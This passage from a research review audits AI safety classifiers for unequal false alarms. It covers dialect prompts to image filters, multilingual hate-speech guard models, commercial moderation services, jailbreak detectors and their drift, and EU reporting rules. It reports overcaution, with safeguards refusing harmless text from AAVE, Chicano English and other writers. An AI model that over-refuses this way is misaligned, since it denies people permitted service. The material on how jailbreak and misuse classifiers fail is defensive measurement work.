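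Kim and colleagues also describe LatentGuard as "over-flagging" harmful dialect prompts, because it caught 52% of harmful prompts in AAVE and 37% of those in SAE. The extra flags are correct, so they do not harm writers the way a false alarm does, but they suggest that the dialect itself raised the score.

To check that the differences were not due to chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which is designed for pairs. Pairs in which a filter gives both prompts the same verdict drop out. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which the filter flags only the dialect prompt, and $c$ the number in which it flags only the SAE prompt. If dialect made no difference, $b$ and $c$ would be about equal. The test statistic is

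$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

NSFW-T flagged about 374 of the harmless SAE prompts and 1,050 of their Chicano English versions, so $b-c$ is about 676. The largest possible $b+c$ is about 1,424, which would mean that no prompt was flagged in both versions. The statistic is therefore at least about 321, well above the 10.8 needed for a p-value of 0.001. The changes in NSFW-T's flag rates on AAVE, Singaporean English and Jamaican English also had p-values below 0.001.

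### Typing errors as a control

A filter might flag dialect prompts only because they are unlike its training text. To test this, Kim and colleagues compared each dialect prompt with a misspelt SAE prompt that was equally far from the original.

The researchers measured the distance between prompts with embeddings from a model called CLIP. The cosine similarity between two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as the texts diverge. For each pair, a program calculated the similarity between the dialect prompt and its SAE original and used it as the target. It then added typing errors to the SAE prompt by replacing, deleting or swapping random characters. It raised the error rate if the result was too similar to the original and lowered it if the result was too different, until the similarity was within about 0.005 of the target or it ran out of attempts. The researchers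 averaged the results over five random sets of typing errors.

In one example, NSFW-T gave a score of 0.05 to an SAE prompt about a boy on a skateboard. The AAVE version scored 0.92, and an SAE version with typing errors scored 0.04. The next table compares the average effects in percentage points. The last column is the dialect effect minus the typo effect.

| Filter and prompts | Dialect | Change with dialect | Change with typos | Difference |
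|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless | Chicano English | +28.2 | −0.1 | +28.3 |
| NSFW-T, harmless | AAVE | +16.8 | 0.0 | +16.8 |
| NSFW-T, harmless | Jamaican English | −7.5 | −0.1 | −7.4 |
| LatentGuard, harmless | AAVE | +4.3 | +3.1 | +1.2 |
| LatentGuard, harmless | Singaporean English | +4.8 | +3.4 | +1.4 |
| LatentGuard, harmless | Jamaican English | +2.7 | +5.2 | −2.5 |
| OpenAI, harmful | AAVE | −3.1 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
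| OpenAI, harmful | Jamaican English | −4.6 | −2.8 | −1.8 |

Typing errors barely changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, so distance from SAE, at least as CLIP measures it, cannot explain the extra false alarms on AAVE and Chicano English. Something specific to those texts raised their scores.

Kim and colleagues describe the effect of typing errors as negligible in general, but these errors alone account for about 70% of LatentGuard's extra false alarms on AAVE and Singaporean English. Unfamiliar text is therefore probably the main cause of those false alarms. Typing errors alone also account for more than half of the harmful Jamaican prompts that OpenAI's tool newly missed. The three filters thus seem to fail for different reasons.

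The control has two weaknesses. CLIP may measure distance differently from the filter, so a misspelt prompt and a dialect prompt that are equally far from the original by CLIP's measure may not be by NSFW-T's. The dialect versions also often sound more casual than the originals, an effect that typing errors don't reproduce. For instance, a Chicano English version of a caption about a train describes its lights as "all glowing and stuff", and its score rose from 0.15 to 0.93. NSFW-T might also give higher scores to casual SAE. A third set of prompts, in informal SAE, would separate the effect of dialect from that of informality.

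### Surprise does not predict the false alarms

NSFW-T flagged Chicano English more often than any other variety and treated Indian English like SAE. Yet Yang found that Indian English had about four times the perplexity of SAE, while Chicano English had only about 1.5 times. If these filters tracked surprise, they should flag the dialects with the highest perplexity most often.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies made their dialect texts differently. Yang used a program that applies grammatical rules, while Kim and colleagues gave a language model a few examples and asked it to rewrite prompts. The language model seems to have changed the Indian English prompts least. Their average CLIP similarity to the SAE originals was 0.97 for harmful prompts and 0.75 for harmless ones, both the highest of the five dialects. Indian English may have had little or no effect on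 NSFW-T partly because the rewritten prompts differed so little from the originals.

Jamaican English is better evidence that NSFW-T does not respond to unfamiliarity in general. The harmless Jamaican English prompts were slightly less similar to SAE than the AAVE ones (0.67 against 0.69), and spellings such as "likkle gyal" for "little girl" are surely rare in most training text. NSFW-T still flagged these prompts half as often as the SAE ones. Calculating the prompts' perplexity would be a more direct test, but the study did not do this.

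Kim and colleagues also tested PromptGuard, which did over-censor Indian English more than SAE. It adds a learned safety instruction to a prompt's embedding before the image generator uses it. They counted a harmless request as over-censored if the safeguard made the picture match the request much less well. By this measure, PromptGuard over-censored 20% of SAE prompts, 40% of Indian English prompts and 42% to 50% of prompts in the other dialects. The measure is rough because changes in a picture's quality or layout can also make it match less well. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image itself, over-censored less than 1% of prompts in every variety. Without any safeguard, the generator's pictures were about equally harmful across dialects.

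### How far the audit applies to real writers

No speaker of the five dialects wrote or checked the prompts. The language model may have exaggerated some features or reproduced stereotypes, so a filter that reacts to its AAVE prompts may react less to AAVE written by people.

The rewriting could also have changed the content of the requests. Kim and colleagues checked this by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the dialect prompts back into SAE and comparing the results with the originals. An automated judge rated the content the same in 98.5% of pairs. The lowest rate was 93.2%, for harmless Chicano English prompts, and for most of the rest the judge's answers were contradictory. Changed content is therefore unlikely to explain a 28-point rise in false alarms, though the check does not test whether the dialect was natural.

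Image prompts are also unusual texts. The harmless ones describe photographs of food, animals, trains and similar subjects, often as lists with camera settings. NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of them even in SAE, which would be a very high rate for a chatbot's misuse classifier. The audit shows that a trained filter can penalise particular dialects for reasons other than unfamiliarity, but its percentages should not be applied to chatbots. A retraining experiment in the same study suggests that a shortage of dialect examples is one cause of the problem.

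### Harmful text that classifiers miss in dialect

OpenAI's tool also missed more harmful text in regional varieties of other languages. It caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in Standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian, and 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic but 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. Its false positive rate stayed below 0.5% in all four varieties. The detection rates are low partly because the harmful prompts include categories, such as logos and cartoon characters, that a general moderation tool may not be designed to catch.

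Missed harmful text affects different people than false alarms do. When a classifier misses harmful text in Bavarian, it helps people who write harmful prompts in the dialect and leaves Bavarian speakers who receive abuse in it less protected.

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, found both kinds of error when general-purpose language models acted as the classifier. Five models rated the toxicity of 380 sentences from 1 to 5, in standard English and in dozens of other varieties from ten language groups. When a model rated a sentence 4 or 5 in English, it gave the sentence a lower rating in other varieties about half the time on average, and far more often in Kurdish and Sotho, a language of southern Africa. The models differed more from one another on sentences they had rated 1 or 2 in English. GPT-4.1 usually raised its rating for fewer than 10% of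 these, while a small Qwen model did so for up to 59% in Sotho.

Part of the fall for toxic sentences is a statistical effect, because the researchers selected sentences with high English ratings, and random variation would lower more of those ratings than it raised. Machine translation, used for most of the texts, may also remove some toxicity, although human raters gave 100 Bengali translations nearly the same average rating as 100 English sentences (2.46 against 2.51). The difference between GPT-4.1 and Qwen is harder to explain in these ways, because both models received the same translations. It suggests that over-flagging of unfamiliar varieties depends heavily on the classifier.

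### Hate-speech tests in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of error using public test suites of texts that native speakers had written or checked. For each language, the suites contain about 900 harmless sentences that look like hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it, and about 140 examples of implicit hate, which demean a group without slurs or swearing. In most languages, they tested the slower guard models on a sample of the harmless sentences.

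The researchers tested a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models: Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion, and PolyGuard with 7 billion. The table gives the results for English and for the two languages that the guard models handled worst. The Hindi sentences are in Latin letters, which is how people often write Hindi online.

| System | Harmless flagged: English | Harmless flagged: Arabic | Harmless flagged: Hindi | Hate missed: English | Hate missed: Arabic | Hate missed: Hindi |
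|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 4% | 0% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 44% | 58% | 42% | 52% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% | 43% | 23% | 15% | 50% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% | 29% | 20% | 9% | 63% | 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 69% | 57% | 1% | 16% | 40% |

The word list matches nothing in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in another script. It therefore raises no false alarms but misses all the hate, so counting only false alarms would make it look fair to Hindi speakers. The three guard models also raised fewer false alarms and missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. Unfamiliar writing made them less likely to flag a text, whereas it would make a perplexity filter more likely to flag it. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the trained classifier flagged none of the harmless Swahili conversations, perhaps because it similarly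 could not interpret them.

With eleven languages, the highest and lowest rates will differ somewhat even if a system treats all languages alike. The researchers estimated this chance difference by shuffling results among languages, keeping sentences built from the same template together. PolyGuard's false alarm rates differed by 12.3 percentage points between Arabic and Hindi, and chance would produce a gap of about 12.6. The larger Qwen3Guard model's gap was also no bigger than chance, and neither was the smaller model's once Hindi was left out. The test supports the paper's claim that PolyGuard under-protects Arabic most, but not its claim that PolyGuard also over-flags Arabic most, though the paper emphasises both.

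The false alarm rates of the word list and the toxicity classifier did differ by more than chance. The classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a threshold of 0.5 flagged the typical harmless sentence in Portuguese but not in French.

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at separating implicit hate from harmless sentences. PolyGuard's AUROC was 0.87 in English but 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi, barely better than guessing. The larger Qwen3Guard did much better than the small one in nine languages but hardly better in Arabic and Hindi, which widened the gap between languages.

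Sabadin and colleagues conclude that the systems classify a text by its surface rather than by what it does. The results fit this view, but all three researchers work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that develops detectors based on behaviour, and they declare this interest. The guard models were also used for a task their developers did not intend, since they normally classify requests to a chatbot. The harmless sentences are deliberately difficult, so the 61% false alarm rate in English is a poor guide to the rate for ordinary messages. The study compares languages, so it does not show how a system treats different groups writing in the same language.

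### Audits of commercial moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services in 2024 with more than five million queries. The table gives each service's false positive rate on four collections of English text.

| Service | ToxiGen (machine-written statements) | Civil Comments (longer comments) | HateXplain (short posts) | SBIC (posts about stereotypes) |
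|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 8% | 44% | 13% |
| Google | 39% | 58% | 77% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 16% | 20% | 61% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 17% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective | 1% | 3% | 42% | 22% |

Every service had its highest false alarm rate on the short posts in HateXplain. Perspective, a service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, wrongly flagged 3% of harmless texts in one collection and 42% in another, so a customer could learn little from a single published rate.

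The researchers changed individual words to estimate how much each contributed to the scores. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. They wrongly flagged replies to hate speech, reclaimed slurs and harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. These errors reflect learned associations with common words, and a language model assigns those words no lower a probability than the words around them.

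This audit groups texts by the people they are about, not by who wrote them. The two overlap because people often write about their own communities, but the audit doesn't measure how much that raises a group's false alarms. An earlier study came closer to measuring this. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021) scored tweets by prominent American drag queens, and many of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The drag queens often used mock insults as a form of friendliness. That study compared average scores for whole accounts, not false positive rates.

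Sabadin and colleagues also describe a 2021 test of two trained models and two commercial services on harmless uses of swear words and reclaimed slurs. The systems recognised almost all of the ordinary swearing as harmless, but only 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs. Both kinds of word look offensive on the surface, so the gap probably arose because training data contain many harmless examples of swearing and few of reclaimed slurs.

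### Rates that AI companies publish

Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to publish false positive rates by dialect or language for classifiers that detect misuse or jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's newer jailbreak defence refuses 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the previous version. These are averages over all users, so even at 0.05%, a group that writes 1% of the traffic could have up to 5% of its messages refused.

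Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* discusses false positives by subject. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier, then rewrote the classifier's rules to distinguish more precisely between safeguarded and permitted topics. The change matters to biologists regardless of the dialect they write in. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives results by language for a safety classifier, but these are scores on general-knowledge questions, which OpenAI says do not directly assess how well the model classifies content.

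Developers of open guard models publish somewhat more. *BabelSafe* (2026) measures the false positive rate of eleven multilingual guard models, and *HaloGuard 1.0* separates false alarms from missed harm in its multilingual results. In *Exstill* (2026), five guard models flagged between 6.8% and 29.2% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, but the paper combines its accuracy figures for French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese into one result. Even a separate rate for each language would not show a gap between dialects, because AAVE and SAE would both count as English.

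## How to audit a misuse or jailbreak classifier for fairness

Companies mostly publish error rates for misuse and jailbreak classifiers as averages over all users, so learning how a classifier treats a particular group usually requires a new test. A company with access to its own traffic can run one in seven steps:

1. Name the decision and the harm that a mistake causes.
2. Define the groups of writers to compare.
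3. Gather real harmless and harmful texts from each group.
4. Have people who cannot see the classifier's verdicts grade how harmful each text is.
5. Compare the groups' flag rates among texts of equal severity.
6. Report how uncertain each rate is.
7. Repeat the audit when the classifier, the users or the attacks change.

Outsiders who can only submit texts and read the verdicts can follow the same steps with texts they have collected elsewhere.

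### The decision and the groups

A flag is often only one stage in a longer process. In Anthropic's two-stage system, for example, a false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check. An audit should therefore count the outcome it is meant to assess, such as refusals or account bans, rather than flags. The auditors should also decide in advance how large a gap would be a problem. They might rule that no group's false positive rate for refusals may reach 0.3%.

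A company should not collect sensitive information such as race, disability and first language from every user just to run an audit. It can pay volunteers to donate texts and describe their own background, or use public collections whose writers have described theirs. It can also group texts by a visible feature, such as AAVE grammar, without guessing who wrote them. This is a narrower test, because many Black users write to a chatbot in SAE and their texts would fall outside the AAVE group.

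Software that guesses a writer's race is a poor way to group writers for an audit. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) warns that such software has known biases and ethical risks. Random mistakes in grouping also make a real gap look smaller. Suppose the false positive rate is 3% for second-language writers and 1% for native writers. If 30% of the people in the auditor's "second-language" group are really native writers, the group's measured rate is only 2.4%. Other mistakes can exaggerate the gap. For example, software that recognises only the most distinctive dialect texts would leave out speakers whose writing is closer to the standard, whom the classifier may flag less often.

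### Collecting and grading texts

An auditor should check the labels in public prompt collections before relying on them. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,674 prompts that one collection listed as jailbreaks. Only 938 met the paper's definition of a general-purpose jailbreak, one that can be combined with any harmful request. Many of the others were role-play stories written for a single purpose. The researchers also replaced the collection's harmless prompts, which came from forums mostly devoted to role-play and world-building, with WildChat conversations.

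Harmful texts are harder to collect because they are rare. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 7,800 messages contains about eight harmful ones, too few to compare how often the classifier misses harm in each group. The auditor can add cases from user reports or from investigations that began without the classifier. Cases the classifier found can't be used to measure how often it misses harm, because it caught all of them.

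Graders should see the groups' texts mixed together, without the classifier's scores, and at least one grader for each text should know the dialect or language well. Small labelling errors matter when false alarms are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 texts labelled harmless is really harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of these. Those correct flags would be counted as false alarms, adding 0.09 percentage points to the measured false positive rate and nearly doubling a true rate of 0.1%. A second grader should therefore recheck every flagged text that the first grader called harmless, with some unflagged texts mixed in so that the second grader can't tell which ones the classifier flagged.

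### Why reviewing only flagged texts is not enough

Reviewing only flagged texts shows how many flags are wrong, but not how many harmful texts the classifier missed or how many harmless texts there were in total. That total is the denominator of the false positive rate.

Suppose a group sends 100,000 messages and the classifier flags 500. Reviewers find that 300 of the flagged messages are harmful and 200 are harmless. They then grade a random sample of 2,000 of the 99,500 unflagged messages and find ten harmful ones. Each message in the sample represents 49.75 unflagged messages, so the classifier probably missed about 498 harmful ones.

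| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 200 |
| Unflagged (estimated from the sample) | 498 | 99,002 |

The false positive rate is 200 out of 99,202, or 0.20%. The classifier caught 300 of about 798 harmful messages, or 38%, but this estimate is uncertain because it depends on only ten messages. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 56%, and the false positive rate hardly changes across that range.

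When harm is this rare, a company that knows how many messages each group sent could get almost the same false positive rate by dividing the 200 false alarms by all 100,000 messages. But it would not know how many unflagged messages were borderline, so it could not compare groups at equal severity. It also could not tell whether a group has few false alarms because the classifier cannot process its language and misses most of the harm.

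With a purely random sample, graders spend much of their time on obviously harmless messages. The company can take more messages from just below the threshold, where missed harm is more likely, as long as it also samples the rest. It must then weight each graded message by the inverse of its chance of selection. If it grades one in ten messages from just below the threshold and one in 100 of the rest, each graded message counts as ten in the first group and 100 in the second.

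The dataset by Piet and colleagues shows how selective review can affect a benchmark. They ran the WildChat prompts through a language model and checked by hand only the 1,200 whose responses a moderation tool flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks and labelled the remaining 19,650 prompts harmless, although nobody had checked about 18,500 of them. A false positive rate of 0.1% on this set is about 20 flags, so a detector that correctly flagged even a few undiscovered jailbreaks would look noticeably worse than it is.

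Appeals are another selective source of evidence. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, describes a period in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled. Total appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was removing more permitted content, but it does not show how much, because many people who are wrongly blocked never appeal. Davy notes that some groups are also more likely to appeal than others. A group with few successful appeals may have suffered few mistakes, or its members may not know how to appeal.

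### How raters' identities affect the labels

An audit can compare texts of equal severity only if the graders judge severity in the same way for every group. Sachdeva and colleagues tested a related assumption on 50,000 social media comments, which 10,000 people had rated on ten questions about insult, violence, dehumanisation and other aspects of hate speech. Their model separates the comment from the person who rated it:

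$$\ln\frac{P(\text{rating } k)}{P(\text{rating } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the hatefulness of comment $n$. The term $\delta_i$ is higher for questions about more extreme content, such as genocide, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of moving up to rating $k$ from the one below. The term $\alpha_j$ measures how reluctant rater $j$ is to give high ratings. If a rater's reluctance depends on which group a comment is about, the ratings show *differential rater functioning*, the rater equivalent of differential item functioning.

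The researchers could estimate reluctance twice for 4,276 raters, once from comments aimed at Black people and once from comments aimed at white people. For the median Black rater, the odds of choosing a higher rating were 1.42 times as high for comments aimed at Black people as for equally hateful comments aimed at white people. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97. If a rater would choose the higher of two adjacent ratings 30% of the time, multiplying the odds by 1.42 raises this to 38%.

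The two groups of raters overlapped widely, and most individual raters showed no statistically significant difference. But in a second model, which covered more racial groups, people also tended to give higher ratings to comments aimed at their own group. The effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters. Politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation were also associated with how raters treated comments about Black and white people, while income and education were not.

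Black raters agreed with one another about as much as white raters did, so a standard consistency check that measures agreement within each group would not have shown that the groups judged some comments differently.

The study had no information about who wrote the comments, so it grouped them by the people they were about. It therefore doesn't show how raters judge writing by members of their own group. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that outsiders may mistake a reclaimed slur for hate speech. Raters from the writer's group might give such a comment lower ratings than outsiders would, whereas people in the study tended to give higher ratings to attacks on their own group.

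An auditor can reduce these problems by assigning raters to texts at random and having people from inside and outside each group rate the same texts. The model can then adjust for a rater who is strict or lenient about everything, but not for a prejudice that all the raters share. If the gap between groups depends substantially on whose labels are used, the auditor should report both results.

Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because some comments may have no single correct rating. They also argue against relying on minority raters to label all the hateful comments about their own group, and suggest giving majority-group raters more training instead.

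### Paired rewrites and matched traffic

An auditor can compare groups by rewriting the same text in two ways or by finding real texts of equal severity. The image-filter audit described earlier used rewrites, which keep the request the same but may sound unnatural.

In *Watching the Watchers*, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) set two conditions for paired tests that replace the name of a majority group with that of a minority. The substitution must not add an insult or another unwanted connotation, and the rest of the sentence must not interact with it in a special way, for example by evoking a stereotype about only one of the groups. To meet these conditions, they used 34 pairs of neutral terms and mostly short, explicit sentences. This gave 25,738 sentence pairs from artificial templates and 9,190 from a more varied collection.

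Four commercial moderation services gave slightly higher toxicity scores to text about most minority groups than to text about the corresponding majority, most consistently for LGBTQ+ people. When the researchers also tested the services on labelled collections of text, the services again flagged text about LGBTQ+ people too often. The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, because the tests have different sources of error: unnatural substitutions in the first and bad labels in the second.

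Changing a message's dialect is harder than replacing one word. An auditor can start with a real message by a dialect speaker and ask someone fluent in both varieties to rewrite it in the standard language. The dialect version is then natural, though the standard version may be less so. Other speakers should check that the two versions have the same meaning and level of formality.

Matched samples of real traffic avoid artificial wording and include ordinary differences in topic, length and spelling. They show what a group's members experience, but they depend on the severity labels. Even if the labels are correct, one group's "borderline" texts may be more serious on average than another's, so matching on a coarse scale may not remove all of the difference in severity. The auditor can apply the Mantel-Haenszel test and should also report each group's unadjusted false positive rate.

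If the rewrites show a gap and real traffic does not, the rewrites may have exaggerated the dialect, or biased labels may have hidden the gap in the traffic. If only the traffic shows a gap, the cause may be faulty labels or something the rewrites kept the same, such as topic or message length. Running both tests on some of the same real messages makes these explanations easier to tell apart.

### How many texts an audit needs

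Low error rates require large samples. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the false positive rates in two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

harmless texts from each group.

| False positive rates to tell apart | Harmless texts needed per group |
|---|---|
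| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 3% | 770 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | 7,800 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Telling 0.1% from 0.3% takes about ten times as many texts as telling 1% from 3%, although the ratio is the same. The formula also slightly underestimates the number of texts needed when flags are rare, and a common correction raises the 7,800 to about 8,800.

With a sample of 7,800 per group, the audit would show that the gap is probably real but still leave its size uncertain. Eight flags in one group and 23 in the other give rates of 0.10% and 0.29%. The second rate is 2.9 times the first, but the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 1.3 to 6.4.

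An audit with a small sample can miss a high false positive rate. If a classifier flags none of 300 harmless texts from a group, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate for that group is about 1%, because with a true rate of 1% the chance of seeing no flags is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The group could therefore have ten times the false positive rate of a reference group at 0.1%, and the audit could miss the difference. To rule out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence, the auditor needs about 3,000 texts without a flag.

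Texts from a small group are often the hardest to find. If the company knows the reference group's false-alarm rate precisely from a very large sample, about 4,000 texts from the small group are enough to distinguish a rate of 0.3% from 0.1%.

Paired rewrites may also require fewer texts, because only pairs with different verdicts count in the comparison. If the false alarm rates are 0.1% for the standard versions and 0.3% for the dialect versions, the auditor needs about 4,000 pairs when every text flagged in the standard version is also flagged in dialect. If flags on the two versions are unrelated, pairing barely reduces the number needed, which is again about 7,800.

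### Repeated texts and harm per user

These calculations assume that the texts are independent, but one person's messages tend to resemble each other. If each user contributes $m$ texts and the correlation between flags on the same user's texts is $\rho$, the sample is worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent texts. For example, 7,800 texts from 780 users, with a correlation of 0.2, are worth about 2,800. The auditor can take one text from each user or calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole users rather than single texts.

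Because people send many messages, the harm from false alarms also depends on how they are spread across people. Suppose 1,000 people each send 1,000 harmless messages, and the classifier wrongly flags 1,000 of the one million messages, or 0.1%. If the false alarms fall at random, about 630 people get at least one and about 80 get three or more. If the classifier instead reacts to the way ten people write, those ten could get 100 false alarms each. The false alarm rate per message is the same in both cases, but the ten people may find the service unusable.

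The audit should also report how many users in each group had at least one false alarm in a month, and how many had enough to trigger a warning or ban. Users who write more have more chances of a false alarm, so the audit should also compare groups at similar levels of use.

### Intersecting groups

An audit that checks each characteristic separately can miss a problem with a combination of them, but checking combinations quickly increases the number of texts needed. Five dialects, two language backgrounds and two lengths make 20 groups, which would need 156,000 harmless texts at 7,800 per group.

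Suk and Han use a generalised Mantel-Haenszel test to compare all the combined groups at once. The test shows whether any groups differ at equal severity, but not which ones differ or whether the characteristics interact. The auditor can find that out using logistic regression with a term for the combination of characteristics.

Whether message length and language background interact depends on whether the audit compares false positive rates by ratio or by difference. Suppose the rate is 1% for long messages by native writers, 2% for short messages by native writers, 2% for long messages by second-language writers and 4% for short messages by second-language writers. Each characteristic doubles the rate, so the ratios show no interaction. The differences do show one, because adding the two increases of one percentage point to the 1% baseline would give only 3%. The audit report should give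 the 4% itself, because that rate matters to users whichever scale the analyst prefers.

If auditors test 20 groups separately at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result by luck, assuming the tests are independent and no group differs. They should name the most important combinations in advance and collect fresh data before concluding that an unexpected gap is real.

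### Attacks that change over time

An audit covers one version of a classifier, and developers may have to replace that version as attacks change. The dataset by Piet and colleagues contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023. The researchers trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the following nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

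They then retrained the detector every week, using its own classifications of the latest prompts as labels. With the false positive rate fixed at 0.1%, this version caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the detector that was never retrained. Retraining with correct human labels also gave 99.7%.

The method worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. It did badly on new kinds of attack, catching only 12% of prompts from GCG and 9% from AutoDAN, both automated methods. The pace of change in the data is also partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates, and the researchers estimated each template's popularity on a given day from votes on a jailbreak website.

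Self-training could make unequal false alarms worse. If a detector wrongly flags a group's harmless prompts, the next version trains on those prompts as examples of jailbreaks. A wave of attacks in one language could have a similar effect, because a classifier can learn to associate a language with jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues did not compare groups of writers, so their results do not show whether either problem occurred.

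A company can separate changes in the classifier from changes in its users by keeping a fixed set of harmless texts from each group and testing every new version on it before release. Developers must not train on this set. If a group's false positive rate rises on the same texts, the new version caused the rise. The company also needs to label a fresh sample of traffic regularly, because a fixed set cannot represent new topics, users or attacks.

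Repeated audits also find some gaps by chance. Even if the classifier treats both groups alike, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of finding at least one significant gap. A significant gap in a single month is a reason to collect more texts quickly, and a gap in the same direction over several months is much stronger evidence.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires some companies to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation. According to the European Commission, providers of "intermediary services", which include online platforms, have had to report on content moderation at least once a year since 17 February 2024. Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires these reports to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. The article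 exempts micro and small enterprises unless they run a very large platform.

Very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also break down accuracy by each official EU language in their six-monthly reports. The relevant paragraph of Article 42 in Prighter's copy of the law mentions very large platforms but not very large search engines.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template for these reports. Companies must give each automated system's accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are correct), precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of violating content that the system catches). The template does not include a false positive rate. Its instructions refer to these measures "for automatically removed content", which is confusing because recall also depends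 on content that the system failed to remove.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in the new format, which cover the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram gave results for all 24 official languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for seven, though the paper elsewhere describes LinkedIn's figures as divided by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead of language, and Pinterest did neither. Country is a poor substitute for language because a figure for Belgium would combine Dutch, French and German.

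The overall figures also seem to come from very different kinds of test. If accuracy $a$, precision $p$ and recall $r$ all describe the same content, the share of that content that broke the rules must be

$$b = \frac{1-a}{(1-r) + r(1-p)/p}.$$

The last column below applies this formula to the platforms' published figures.

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested content that broke the rules |
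|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube appear to have measured accuracy on content that was nearly all harmless, while Pinterest, X and TikTok appear to have used content that mostly broke the rules. Snapchat's three figures cannot all have been measured on the same content. Some totals may combine several systems, which would make the calculation only a rough guide, but the figures still cannot be compared between companies.

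YouTube's result also shows that accuracy alone can reveal little. Its system caught 0.15% of violating content and was still 98.9% accurate, about the same as a system that flags nothing. Davy calls the accuracy information published under the law essentially meaningless so far. Precision and recall are better measures, but readers also need to know how each company chose the content it tested.

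Even complete reports by language would hide gaps between dialects, and between native and second-language writers of the same language.

How the Digital Services Act applies to chatbots is only partly settled. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Their additional duties apply by January 2027. Reddit and Roblox will then have to report accuracy by language, but Article 42 does not appear to require this of ChatGPT.

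An outside audit of false alarms needs unflagged messages, which researchers could try to obtain through ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The designation allows approved researchers to request data for studying systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, though OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks as a system related to search.

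## Ways to reduce unequal false alarms and what they cost

When an audit finds that a monitor wrongly flags one group more often than another, the developer can change the score, the threshold, the training data or what happens after a flag. Each change suits a different cause, and several let more AI-written or harmful text through.

### Score normalisation

A text can be predictable because its subject leaves little choice of words, whoever writes it. For example, almost anyone would continue "1, 2, 3," with "4, 5, 6". Score normalisation corrects for this by comparing the text's surprisal with the surprisal that a language model's own choices would have at the same points.

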